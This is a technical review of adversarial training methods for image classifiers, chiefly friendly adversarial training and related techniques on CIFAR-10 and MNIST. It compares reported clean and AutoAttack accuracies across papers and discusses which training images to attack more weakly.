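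Their remedy is to start with a small budget, raise it gradually, and repeat the cycle. This gave better robust accuracy than a fixed budget and made training less sensitive to the learning rate, without extra computation. Ding and colleagues' experiment at 24/255 is the clearest evidence for the optimisation account, because training failed with a fixed budget but succeeded when the budget rose slowly to the same size. If the classes had been inseparable at 24/255, raising the budget slowly would not have helped.

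Optimisation can fail in this way even in a model as simple as logistic regression. Large steps can speed up ordinary training, but *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that in adversarial training they can keep the worst-case loss above a fixed level throughout, because the weights oscillate and the harm from the oscillations outweighs the progress.

Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies them one at a time. It could train networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 at a budget such as 20/255, which is above the point of collapse but too small for any cubes to overlap. Half the runs would use the full budget from the start and half would build up to it gradually, and the researchers would measure the mixing in each layer at regular intervals. If the mixing faded whenever extra width or a gradual start made training succeed, it would look like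 a symptom of a network that had not learned the task. If it persisted in networks that had otherwise learned the task, and clean accuracy fell along with it, the crossover argument would be much stronger. The researchers could also save the attacked images from a failed run and train a fresh network of the same size on them. If the fresh network learned them easily, the images themselves did not cause the failure.

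### When a change alters the true class

Distances between the images in a data set don't determine where the true boundary lies. In the one-dimensional example, data at −1 and +1 fit a true boundary at 0 or at 0.5 equally well. If the boundary is at 0.5, an attack with a budget of 0.6 can move +1 to 0.4, which belongs to the other class even though no training point is near it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that changes within the attack's budget can turn one handwritten digit into another. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the picture still shows the same thing. In the invariance-based adversarial examples they studied, the picture comes to show something else but the model's answer stays the same. A model that has learned to ignore every change within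 the budget will also ignore those that alter what the picture shows.

To make such examples, the researchers took an MNIST digit and searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then made the original as similar to that image as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of its labels were for the same new digit.

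| Budget | Successful, automated | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between MNIST classes, and half the smallest is about 0.37. People saw a different digit in some images at a budget below this, where cubes around images from different classes don't overlap.

Robust models did badly on these images. An undefended network agreed with the new human label on 33% of the successful automated examples at 0.3, while a network trained on PGD examples with that budget agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model proven to have at least 87% test accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples at that budget, including the unsuccessful ones, and on only 12% of those made by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies.

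This does cross into another class's territory, but it doesn't cause the damage that Zhang and colleagues describe. The MNIST models fitted the mislabelled points without difficulty and kept their clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this is possible because the data set has gaps. Its digits are centred and upright, so the altered images resemble nothing in it, and no training example conflicts with the wrong label. When they filled some of the gaps by rotating and shifting the digits during training, large budgets became harder to learn, so crossing makes training difficult only where the territory entered contains data.

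The evidence on CIFAR-10 is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judge that attacked images look unchanged at 8/255 and that many change class at 32/255. The results at 16/255 are mixed. One of their examples is a frog that has come to look partly like a deer, which standard training would still label "frog". They also suggest that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

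They blame this conflict for a large loss of clean accuracy. When they doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18 fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. FAT's fell from 84.36% to 75.27%, a little over half as much. One would expect this smaller drop if early stopping keeps some adversarial examples from entering another class's territory. However, 16/255 is also about where Zhang and colleagues saw standard training begin to fail on this architecture, well below the budgets that wider networks can handle.

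The timing also differs from Zhang and colleagues' account. Addepalli and colleagues argue, using a simplified two-class model and example images, that attacks on an ordinary network exploit faint patterns that people ignore, while attacks on a robust network have to change the features that define the class. Attacked frogs should therefore start to look like deer late in training, once the network is fairly robust. But the mixing in Zhang and colleagues' plots comes from a network with no adversarial training, and a frog attacked at that stage still looks like a frog.

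Addepalli and colleagues' own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, tries to allow for changes of class. (The oracle is a person who labels the image.) The budget grows during training, and up to 12/255 every attacked image keeps its original label's claim in full. Beyond that, the method alternates between two kinds of batch:

- In one, the attack pays a penalty for changing how the image looks, as measured by a network-based score of visual similarity. The model learns to give the attacked image the same prediction as the original.
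- In the other, the attack has no such penalty. The model learns to match a blend of its predictions for the original image and for a strongly attacked copy, so a frog that looks partly like a deer may count as partly a deer.

On a ResNet-18, the method reached 80.24% clean accuracy and 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best competing method in the paper's comparison reached 80.47% and 49.87%. A version with neither the visual penalty nor the blended target, which treats every attacked image as still belonging to its original class, reached 77.16% clean accuracy, so allowing for changes of class added about 3 points. This stripped-down version was still 5.5 points above the paper's own run of a related method at 16/255, which reached 71.63%. The two recipes differ in several ways, including the gradual budget, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better optimisation recovered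 more of the lost accuracy than better labels did.

### The version of the claim that survives

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, worst-case examples do not literally cross into another class. They stay closer to their originals than to any training image of another class, and they look unchanged to people. They do enter regions that the current model assigns to other classes, which may make learning harder for a small or barely trained network. A defender of friendly adversarial training (FAT) can therefore argue that milder examples suit what the model can learn at that stage, but not that worst-case examples have the wrong labels. The argument about labels starts to hold at around 16/255, where some attacked images do change class, and it grows stronger with the budget. However, it supports a remedy other than FAT, because FAT stops the attack when the model's prediction changes,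 so it can detect a change in the true class only as reliably as the model can.

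## Is the gain in accuracy paid for in robustness?

At the usual budget, worst-case examples still have correct labels, so the case for friendly adversarial training (FAT) depends on how well the trained networks perform. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a network can become robust without losing accuracy on ordinary images. Their own tests mostly support this, but used only the FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks. Most later comparisons show a loss of robustness under AutoAttack that is largely undetected with PGD.

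### The results from 2020

The best evidence in the original paper is a sweep over τ, the number of steps that PGD takes after the model first misclassifies the example. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every τ from 0 to 10, five times each. At τ = 10 their ten-step FAT is the same as standard adversarial training, so the sweep compares the two methods with the same training setup. Clean accuracy fell as τ grew, while robust accuracy levelled off after about τ = 2 under every test attack (FGSM, C&W, and PGD with 10, 20 or 100 steps). Taken at face value, the later steps reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

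They then trained wide residual networks, starting at τ = 0 and raising τ by one at fixed points in training. They also built FAT for TRADES, which applies the same early stopping to the attack inside TRADES.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (copied) | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
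| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 (copied) | about 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT for TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| FAT for TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At 8/255, FAT appears to gain 2 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, and FAT for TRADES appears to gain 1.7 points while losing 0.6 of a point under PGD-20. But Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper copied both baselines from earlier papers. Mądry and colleagues published the figures in the standard row in 2017, and the 2020 paper took them from Wang and colleagues' 2019 comparison.

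Standard training could do much better than that by then. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, used it to train a WRN-34-10, a network of nearly the same size, with FAT's weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards zero). The network reached 86.14% clean accuracy and 52.08% under PGD-10. Even under AutoAttack it scored 48.72%, which is higher than FAT's score under the weaker PGD-20. The copied row was therefore a poor guide to what standard training could do. However, these numbers don't show that standard training beats FAT, because Pang and colleagues reported each network at its best checkpoint, while Zhang and colleagues reported the last one, and robustness tends to decline late in training.

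The TRADES baseline is more reliable because Zhang and colleagues also downloaded the released TRADES network and tested it themselves. That network scored 57.18% under PGD-20 with random starting points, compared with 56.65% for FAT for TRADES at 8/255, which is about the same gap as before.

With a training budget of 16/255, FAT seems to match standard training on clean images and beat it by 4 points under PGD-20. However, this comparison changes both the stopping rule and the budget. Standard training probably couldn't have used the larger budget well, since its clean accuracy fell to 64.93% when Addepalli and colleagues tried 16/255 on a ResNet-18. Being able to train at 16/255 is an advantage of early stopping, but it doesn't show that early stopping at 8/255 doesn't reduce robustness.

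The appendix contains an early sign that the gain in accuracy comes with a loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues also added early stopping to MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasises images the model gets wrong. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 83.62% to 86.40%. The PGD-20 score fell by 0.35 of a point, but the C&W score fell by 1.39 points.

### The same recipe under AutoAttack

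Pang and colleagues compared standard training with FAT's early stopping while holding the network, the budget of 8/255 and every other training setting fixed, a test that the 2020 paper lacked. Training lasted 110 epochs, with τ starting at 0 and rising by one at two chosen epochs. The last column of the table divides the accuracy lost under AutoAttack by the gain in clean accuracy.

| Network | Epochs at which τ rises | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack points lost per clean point gained |
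|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard training | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% | 0.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% | 0.81 |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard training | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | – |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% | 0.90 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% | 1.26 |
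| WRN-34-10 | 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% | 0.87 |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in all six runs. Robust accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points under PGD-10 and by 1.9 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack.

In the first ResNet-18 run, the network classified 400 more of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack, but 191 fewer under AutoAttack. The number of images it got right but AutoAttack could still flip therefore grew by 591, from 3,401 to 3,992. In the terms of the TRADES paper, the boundary error grew by more than the natural error shrank.

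Some users should still accept that trade. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of all inputs, so that overall accuracy is (1 − q) times the clean accuracy plus q times the robust accuracy. The first ResNet-18 run then beats standard training if q is below about 68%, and the least favourable run on the wide network does so if q is below 44%. Most systems face far fewer attacks than that, but the same arithmetic would favour almost any way of weakening the training, including no adversarial training at all, so it doesn't show whether early stopping is a good way to do it.

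The wide network gained less clean accuracy and lost more robustness for each point it gained, as would be expected from Mądry and colleagues' argument about capacity. It can already fit most of its worst-case training examples, so training with a milder attack recovers less accuracy.

Pang and colleagues also tested a gentle start alone, raising the budget from 0 to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs before running full attacks. On the ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by less than 0.3 of a point and AutoAttack accuracy fell by less than 0.4. So at this budget, FAT's extra accuracy comes from attacks that stay mild for much longer, rather than from a gentle start. On both networks, the run that reached τ = 2 soonest lost the least robustness, although the differences are under a point and could be noise.

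### Why PGD misses part of the loss

On the ResNet-18, the PGD-10 score exceeds the AutoAttack score by 5.1 points after standard training and by 6.1 to 7.2 points after early-stopped training. On the wide network, the gap grows from 4.4 points to between 5.9 and 6.6. Early stopping evidently leaves more images on which PGD fails but another attack succeeds.

The most likely reason is that the training and test attacks are so similar. FAT generates its examples by following a path that increases the cross-entropy loss and stopping soon after the path crosses the boundary. The network learns to resist the first part of this path, and PGD follows much the same path at test time. Mistakes elsewhere in the cube remain unless training happens to reach them. Zhang and colleagues offered a related explanation for their poor C&W results at large budgets. It remains a conjecture for FAT at 8/255,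 because Pang and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack score, not the scores of its four attacks.

One of those four replaces the cross-entropy loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the lead of the strongest wrong class by the spread of the top scores:

$$\frac{\max_{j\neq y} g_j(x)-g_y(x)}{g_{(1)}(x)-g_{(3)}(x)}.$$

Here $g_j$ is the score of class j, y is the correct class, and $g_{(1)}$ and $g_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio becomes positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so an attacker who raises it is directly trying to cause a mistake. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio, which removes one common cause of vanishing gradients.

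The loss used in an attack can change how two defenses compare. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, compared a wide network trained with MART against one trained with their own method, ARoW, a version of TRADES with a heavier penalty on vulnerable images. Under the cross-entropy version of APGD, MART scored 56.30% and ARoW 56.37%. With the DLR loss, MART scored 51.87% and ARoW 55.17%, a difference of more than 3 points that testing with cross-entropy alone would have missed.

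### The best checkpoint and the last

Yu and colleagues tested a method similar to FAT. They kept the budget at 8/255 but stopped each attack once the loss reached 1.5, so the attack was milder on images that are easy to fool and stayed at full strength on the rest. They ran the comparison twice on a PreAct ResNet-18, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which suppresses robust overfitting by perturbing the network's weights as well as the images during training.

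| Training | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% |
| Stopped at loss 1.5 | Best | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% |
| Standard | Last | 83.89% | 45.28% | 42.88% |
| Stopped at loss 1.5 | Last | 85.31% | 47.06% | 42.77% |
| Standard with AWP | Best | 81.47% | 55.54% | 49.96% |
| Stopped at loss 1.5, with AWP | Best | 83.74% | 56.97% | 48.38% |
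| Standard with AWP | Last | 80.20% | 54.88% | 49.28% |
| Stopped at loss 1.5, with AWP | Last | 82.85% | 55.16% | 46.99% |

In all four comparisons, training with the milder attack raised the PGD-20 score and lowered the AutoAttack score. A researcher who tested only with PGD would have reported that the method improves both accuracy and robustness.

How much robustness is lost by training with the milder attack depends heavily on the checkpoint. Without AWP, the milder attack lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and raised clean accuracy by less than a point. At the last checkpoint, it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points with almost no loss of robustness, but by then standard training had lost more than 5 points of its own robustness to overfitting, which made it a weaker baseline. With AWP, standard training declined by less than a point, and the milder attack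 clearly reduced robustness at both checkpoints (by 1.6 and 2.3 points). I would therefore put little weight on the gain at the last checkpoint without AWP, and the FAT results from 2020 all come from last checkpoints.

Weak attacks may not fully explain the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. When Yu and colleagues let the budget grow to 14/255, which makes the attack on resistant images stronger than usual, the best checkpoint scored 55.59% under PGD-20 and 48.61% under AutoAttack. That 7-point gap is well above the 4.4 points of standard training. These attacks still stopped at a loss of 1.5, so the stopping rule itself may train the network to resist PGD in particular.

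### Settings that matter as much as the attack

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable, because the differences between training recipes can be larger than the effect under study. Pang and colleagues listed the settings behind 21 methods for CIFAR-10 and found three different values of weight decay and training runs of anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs. They then varied the weight decay alone in standard training on a WRN-34-10:

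| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy changes by more than 7 points under PGD-10 and nearly 6 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy barely changes. In their tests, early stopping never changed the AutoAttack score by even half as much.

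FAT, TRADES and Mądry and colleagues all used a weight decay of 0.0002, so weight decay doesn't explain FAT's original gains. But the 2020 comparisons used this poor setting, and their results may not hold at a better one. Ding and colleagues' max-margin (MMA) training also used 0.0002, with a learning rate three times the usual value. Pang and colleagues chose FAT for their test of early stopping because it was simple. They didn't retrain MMA, so its published scores are hard to compare with the others.

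AutoAttack's public leaderboard shows how little it takes to change a ranking. In late 2020 it listed TRADES at 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack, and the network from Zhang and colleagues' FAT paper at 84.52% and 53.51%. The clean accuracy suggests that this second network is FAT for TRADES trained at 16/255, since the version trained at 8/255 reached about 86.6%. If so, early stopping with a doubled budget gave up 0.4 of a point of clean accuracy and gained 0.4 of a point of robustness, which is close to no change at all. (The TRADES test also used a very slightly smaller budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255.)

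Pang and colleagues then retrained ordinary TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005. Averaged over five runs, it reached 85.49% clean accuracy and 53.94% robust accuracy, both higher than the FAT network's. When they kept the original weight decay, their TRADES network scored 51.85% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031, more than a percentage point below the released TRADES network. That shortfall is nearly three times the gap between the two leaderboard entries.

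Other settings can raise clean accuracy with less loss of robustness than early stopping. Batch normalisation can use averages from the current batch or stored averages. Using the stored averages while generating the attacks raised the wide network's clean accuracy from 86.07% to 87.38% and lowered its AutoAttack score by only 0.26 points. That is a loss of 0.2 points of robustness per point of accuracy gained, less than in any of the six early-stopping runs. On the ResNet-18, both scores rose. Yang, Kong and Kim found that averaging the weights over the later epochs raised the AutoAttack score of standard training on a WRN-34-10 from 51.35% to 53.98%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

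For the same reason, a test of FAT without a matching baseline doesn't settle much. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked two FAT-trained networks with APGD at a budget of 0.031. A ResNet reached 81.89% clean accuracy and 52.00% under attack, and a vision transformer reached 92.36% and 25.00%. They did not also train both networks on worst-case examples, which would have provided the baseline.

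### Comparing whole curves

Early stopping usually reduces robustness to some extent, but so does every other simple way of making an adversarially trained network more accurate, such as lowering the training budget from 8/255 to 6/255 or reducing the penalty weight in TRADES. The useful comparison is how much robustness each method loses for the same gain in accuracy.

To compare the trade-offs, researchers would train one series of networks using FAT with τ from 0 to 10, a second using standard adversarial training with budgets from, say, 4/255 to 8/255, and a third using TRADES with a range of weights. They would keep everything else the same, including the architecture, the training recipe and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and repeat each setting several times. They would test every network with AutoAttack at 8/255 and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for each series.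 If the FAT curve lay above the other two, early stopping would sacrifice less robustness for the same clean accuracy. If the curves coincided, adjusting τ would give the same trade-off as adjusting the budget or the TRADES weight.

None of these studies ran that comparison in full. Zhang and colleagues varied τ but didn't use AutoAttack, and they only tried training budgets of about 8/255 and above. Yang, Kong and Kim trained TRADES at budgets from 4/255 to 12/255. According to their caption, the test budget was always 8/255, but the network trained at 4/255 scored 71.29% under AutoAttack, more than 20 points above the network trained at 8/255. They must have tested each network at its own training budget, so the scores can't be used for this comparison.

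Their ARoW experiments come closest. On a ResNet-18, they varied ARoW's penalty weight and separately added FAT's early stopping:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW, weight 5 | 82.53% | 55.08% | 51.33% |
| ARoW, weight 4 | 83.73% | 54.20% | 50.55% |
| ARoW, weight 3 | 84.65% | 54.23% | 50.11% |
| ARoW, weight 2.5 | 85.30% | 53.80% | 49.66% |
| ARoW with early stopping | 86.21% | 53.37% | 50.07% |

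Lowering the weight from 5 to 2.5 reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 0.60 of a point for each point of clean accuracy gained. If that trend continued, ARoW without early stopping would score about 49.1% under AutoAttack at 86.21% clean accuracy. The early-stopped version scored a point more. It also did better under AutoAttack than the network with a weight of 2.5, despite a lower PGD-20 score, so judging by PGD-20 alone would understate the benefit of early stopping here.

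This is the best evidence that early stopping can improve accuracy with less loss of robustness, but it comes from one setting and the margin is only a point. Two of the paper's own experiments with a weight of 3.5 differed by half a point in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in AutoAttack accuracy. Adding early stopping to TRADES on the same architecture had a much smaller effect. Clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 82.96% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.63% to 49.83%, and the second change is within the margin of error. Early stopping therefore did not reduce robustness in this case, but it added little accuracy.

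Yu and colleagues' results point the other way. They kept stopping the attack at a loss of 1.5 and raised the largest allowed budget step by step. At 9/255, the best checkpoint had 81.04% clean accuracy and 47.72% under AutoAttack, both lower than standard training's 82.02% and 48.23%. Matching standard training's robustness took a budget of 13/255, which lowered clean accuracy to 77.40%. The resulting curve of clean accuracy against robustness therefore runs below standard training. This bears on FAT only indirectly, because an attack that stops at a fixed loss can end well before or well after the model first misclassifies the example.

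For FAT in its basic form, only Pang and colleagues' controlled test gives usable figures for how much robustness is lost per point of accuracy gained. On the ResNet-18, the loss ranges from 0.48 to 0.81 points, compared with 0.60 when ARoW's penalty weight is reduced. The training recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that early stopping alone moves a network along the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness rather than avoiding it.

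## Which training images can be attacked more weakly?

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack early on every image that PGD can fool within the budget. If only some of those images cause the loss in clean accuracy, a trainer could weaken the attack on them alone and keep more of the robustness. The obvious candidates are near-boundary images, which the model classifies correctly but with a very small margin. Researchers disagree about whether training should attack these images more strongly or more weakly.

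### More weight or lighter demands

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), published in 2021, presses harder. Five of the seven researchers who proposed FAT also worked on GAIRAT, and it relies on the same signal, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model:

1. Run PGD on each image and count the steps before the model's first mistake.
2. Treat a low count as a sign that the image lies close to the decision boundary.
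3. Give images with low counts a large weight and images with high counts a small one.
4. Multiply the loss on each attacked image by its weight, then update the model.

Suppose GAIRAT gives a weight of 1.8 to a cat image that the model misclassifies after one attack step, and 0.2 to a dog image that the model still classifies correctly after all ten. If their losses are equal, the cat image contributes nine times as much to the training loss. FAT would stop the attack on the cat image after that first step, while GAIRAT gives the image more weight because it is easy to attack.

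MAIL, another method from 2021, also gives more weight to images near the boundary, but it measures closeness using margins based on the model's class probabilities. Its designers considered the existing measures unreliable because a ten-step attack can produce only eleven different counts, and each count depends on the path PGD happens to take.

Neither method has done well against stronger attacks. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) report that GAIRAT was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. They think this refutes GAIRAT's central claim. The AutoAttack scores below are also poor.

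Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2022, eases the demands on near-boundary images. It adds artificial helper examples to stop training from creating larger margins than necessary. Moderate-margin training belongs on the same side. So does temporal ensembling, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues developed because they thought that insisting on full confidence in one label made the model memorise such images. It leaves the attack at full strength and softens the target:

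1. Attack the image and record the model's class probabilities for the result.
2. Add them to a running average from earlier passes through the data.
3. Train on the correct label as usual, with a penalty for departing from the running average.

If the model has averaged a 40% probability of "cat" for an attacked cat image over many passes, the penalty makes a sudden jump to 99% less likely. The penalty hardly affects an easy image, because the model's average prediction for it is already confident.

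Wang and colleagues collected scores for several of these methods in their 2026 paper on Robust Alignment. These are for a PreAct ResNet-18:

| Method | Treatment of near-boundary images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training with weight averaging | No special treatment | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | More weight | 79.50% | 39.60% |
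| Temporal ensembling | Softer targets | 82.04% | 50.12% |

GAIRAT and MAIL are worse than weight-averaged standard training on both measures. But attacking some images more weakly doesn't guarantee robustness either, since max-margin (MMA) training scored only 37.20% under AutoAttack in the same comparison. ARoW, from Yang and colleagues, regularises vulnerable images more heavily and still exceeded 51% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18.

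Most of these scores come from other papers, with different training recipes, and some are hard to reconcile. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, Wang and colleagues list MAIL at 60.74% clean accuracy and 22.44% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18. Another of their tables lists it at 46.50% and 16.70% on a PreAct ResNet-18, which is almost the same network. Differences of a point or two between copied scores therefore mean little, but GAIRAT's deficit on CIFAR-10 is probably too large for the training recipe alone to explain.

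### Weakening the attack on one group at a time

In another experiment that bears directly on the dispute, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They used standard adversarial training, except that they left images the model already misclassified unmodified, as in MMA training. They counted a correctly classified image as near-boundary if an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could fool the model. This is smaller than the gap between neighbouring colour values in a stored photograph, so these images have almost no margin.

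They then weakened the attack on one group at a time. In some runs, the near-boundary images received a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, or none, while the other images received the full attack. In other runs, they swapped the two groups' treatments.

Wang and colleagues found that weakening the attack on training images near the decision boundary hardly changed robust accuracy, and that a well-chosen small perturbation on these images raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. They plot these results as curves and give no exact scores in their discussion.

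This may explain GAIRAT's poor results. If the model gains most of its robustness from images with larger margins, GAIRAT gives less weight to the most useful examples. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the attack, not the weight of the examples.

The comparison between the two groups is also flawed because images with a margin below 0.8/255 are probably a small minority. Weakening the attack on all the others therefore removes most of the adversarial training, which would reduce robustness even if every image contributed equally. A fairer control would weaken the attack on an equally large random sample of the other images. If robustness fell further with the random sample than with the near-boundary images, that would show that the full-strength attack matters less for near-boundary images.

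The gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain by group size alone. Wang and colleagues think that full perturbations of near-boundary images contain few patterns that a model can learn and apply to new images, so they complicate the decision boundary to no purpose. They attribute this to a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation of it. In the ideal case, which they call Robust Alignment, the representation at every layer would change in proportion to the perturbation:

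$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\bigl(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\bigr),\qquad 0\le\mu\le 1.$$

Here h is the output of a layer, Δ is the full perturbation and μ is the fraction of it applied. When half the perturbation is applied, the representation should be halfway between those of the original and attacked images. The experiment measures accuracy, not alignment, so it is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it.

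### The full method and its scores

Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) is a training method based on this finding. It first attacks each image with a budget of 0.8/255. If the model still classifies the result correctly, RAAT trains on the image under a full-strength attack. Otherwise, it trains on the weakly attacked image. RAAT repeats the check with the current model as training proceeds, so an image that gains enough margin returns to the full attack. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack usually fail the check too, and in the published objective they also receive the weak attack.

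RAAT also adds a regulariser, which makes two versions of the same image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both at full strength, and blends the attacked versions in a random proportion. It pushes the model's prediction for the blend towards its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportion. The regulariser applies to every correctly classified image, so it still attacks images near the boundary at full strength.

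RAAT uses both a weaker attack and a regulariser, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of the weaker attack. Wang and colleagues tested the two separately in an ablation on CIFAR-10. Each improved both clean accuracy and robustness on its own, so the weaker attack helps even without the regulariser. They chart the gains but don't give their sizes in the text. They also varied the threshold that defines a near-boundary image and found that a suitable choice improved both measures.

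The main comparison is more reliable than the collected scores because Wang and colleagues trained every network in it themselves, three times each. Cons-AT, an earlier method, requires the model's predictions for two attacked versions of a photograph to match, but it does not treat images near the decision boundary differently.

| Network and method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
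|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 82.92% | 51.81% | 48.51% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18, Cons-AT | 83.42% | 53.20% | 49.37% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18, RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 51.07% | 47.94% |
| WRN-28-10, standard | 87.49% | 55.81% | 52.03% | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10, Cons-AT | 86.90% | 55.71% | 52.95% | 50.83% |
| WRN-28-10, RAAT | 87.54% | 58.22% | 54.68% | 51.76% |

On the ResNet-18, RAAT improves on standard training by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.7 points under PGD-10, but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack, the stronger test. It leads Cons-AT by less than 0.3 points on both clean accuracy and AutoAttack, about as much as repeated runs of one method vary. On the wide network, RAAT leads both methods by nearly a point under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is the same as that of standard training.

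Wang and colleagues also compared RAAT with nine related methods on CIFAR-100, using the average of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. RAAT came first with 42.09%, ahead of MAIL at 41.59% and HAT at 41.47%. They took the scores for the nine methods from earlier papers. Cons-AT, which was not among the nine, averaged 41.96% in their own runs, only 0.13 points below RAAT.

The last comparison covers 11 methods on a PreAct ResNet-18, again with many scores taken from other papers. Wang and colleagues added their method to the code of ReBAT, a 2023 method designed to balance the attacker's strength against the model's. The combination reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. Both measures again improve, though modestly, whereas FAT's early stopping usually improves one and worsens the other.

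### Hard images and memorisation

Other researchers have approached the same problem by focusing on images that are hard to learn. These are a different group, because the model may get a hard image wrong for most of training, and the image then has no margin.

Liu and colleagues rank each training image by its average loss under attack throughout training. The hardest CIFAR-10 images are more varied than the easiest, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled. The ranking depends mainly on the images and the attack, and hardly at all on the network's architecture.

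Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 images at a time, with equal numbers from each class. Adversarial training on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, which is a decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Training on a random selection showed the usual decline, and training on the hardest images failed. They ranked the images separately for training without attacks, and the 10,000 hardest in that ranking still produced networks with reasonable test accuracy, so difficulty alone doesn't make training fail.

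Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on how sharply each network's output can change with its input. The limit was higher after training on the hardest images than after training on the easiest, by a factor of about 12 at a budget of 2/255 and 39 at 8/255. A network whose output can change more sharply is usually easier to attack, so this fits the idea that full-strength attacks on hard images lead to a more fragile model.

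A network trained on all the images learned the easy ones first. Later in training, the loss fell fastest on the hardest images, just as the robust test error was rising. This timing suggests that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, though both could happen late for another reason. The experiments on subsets make the causal explanation more plausible.

Their remedy is the opposite of GAIRAT's. They weight each image by the probability the model assigns to the correct class under attack, so hard images count for less. Added to a fast training method on a wide network, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%. Softer targets, based on a running average much like that of temporal ensembling, raised it to 51.17%. The 44.48% figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the comparison doesn't include clean accuracy, which may have fallen.

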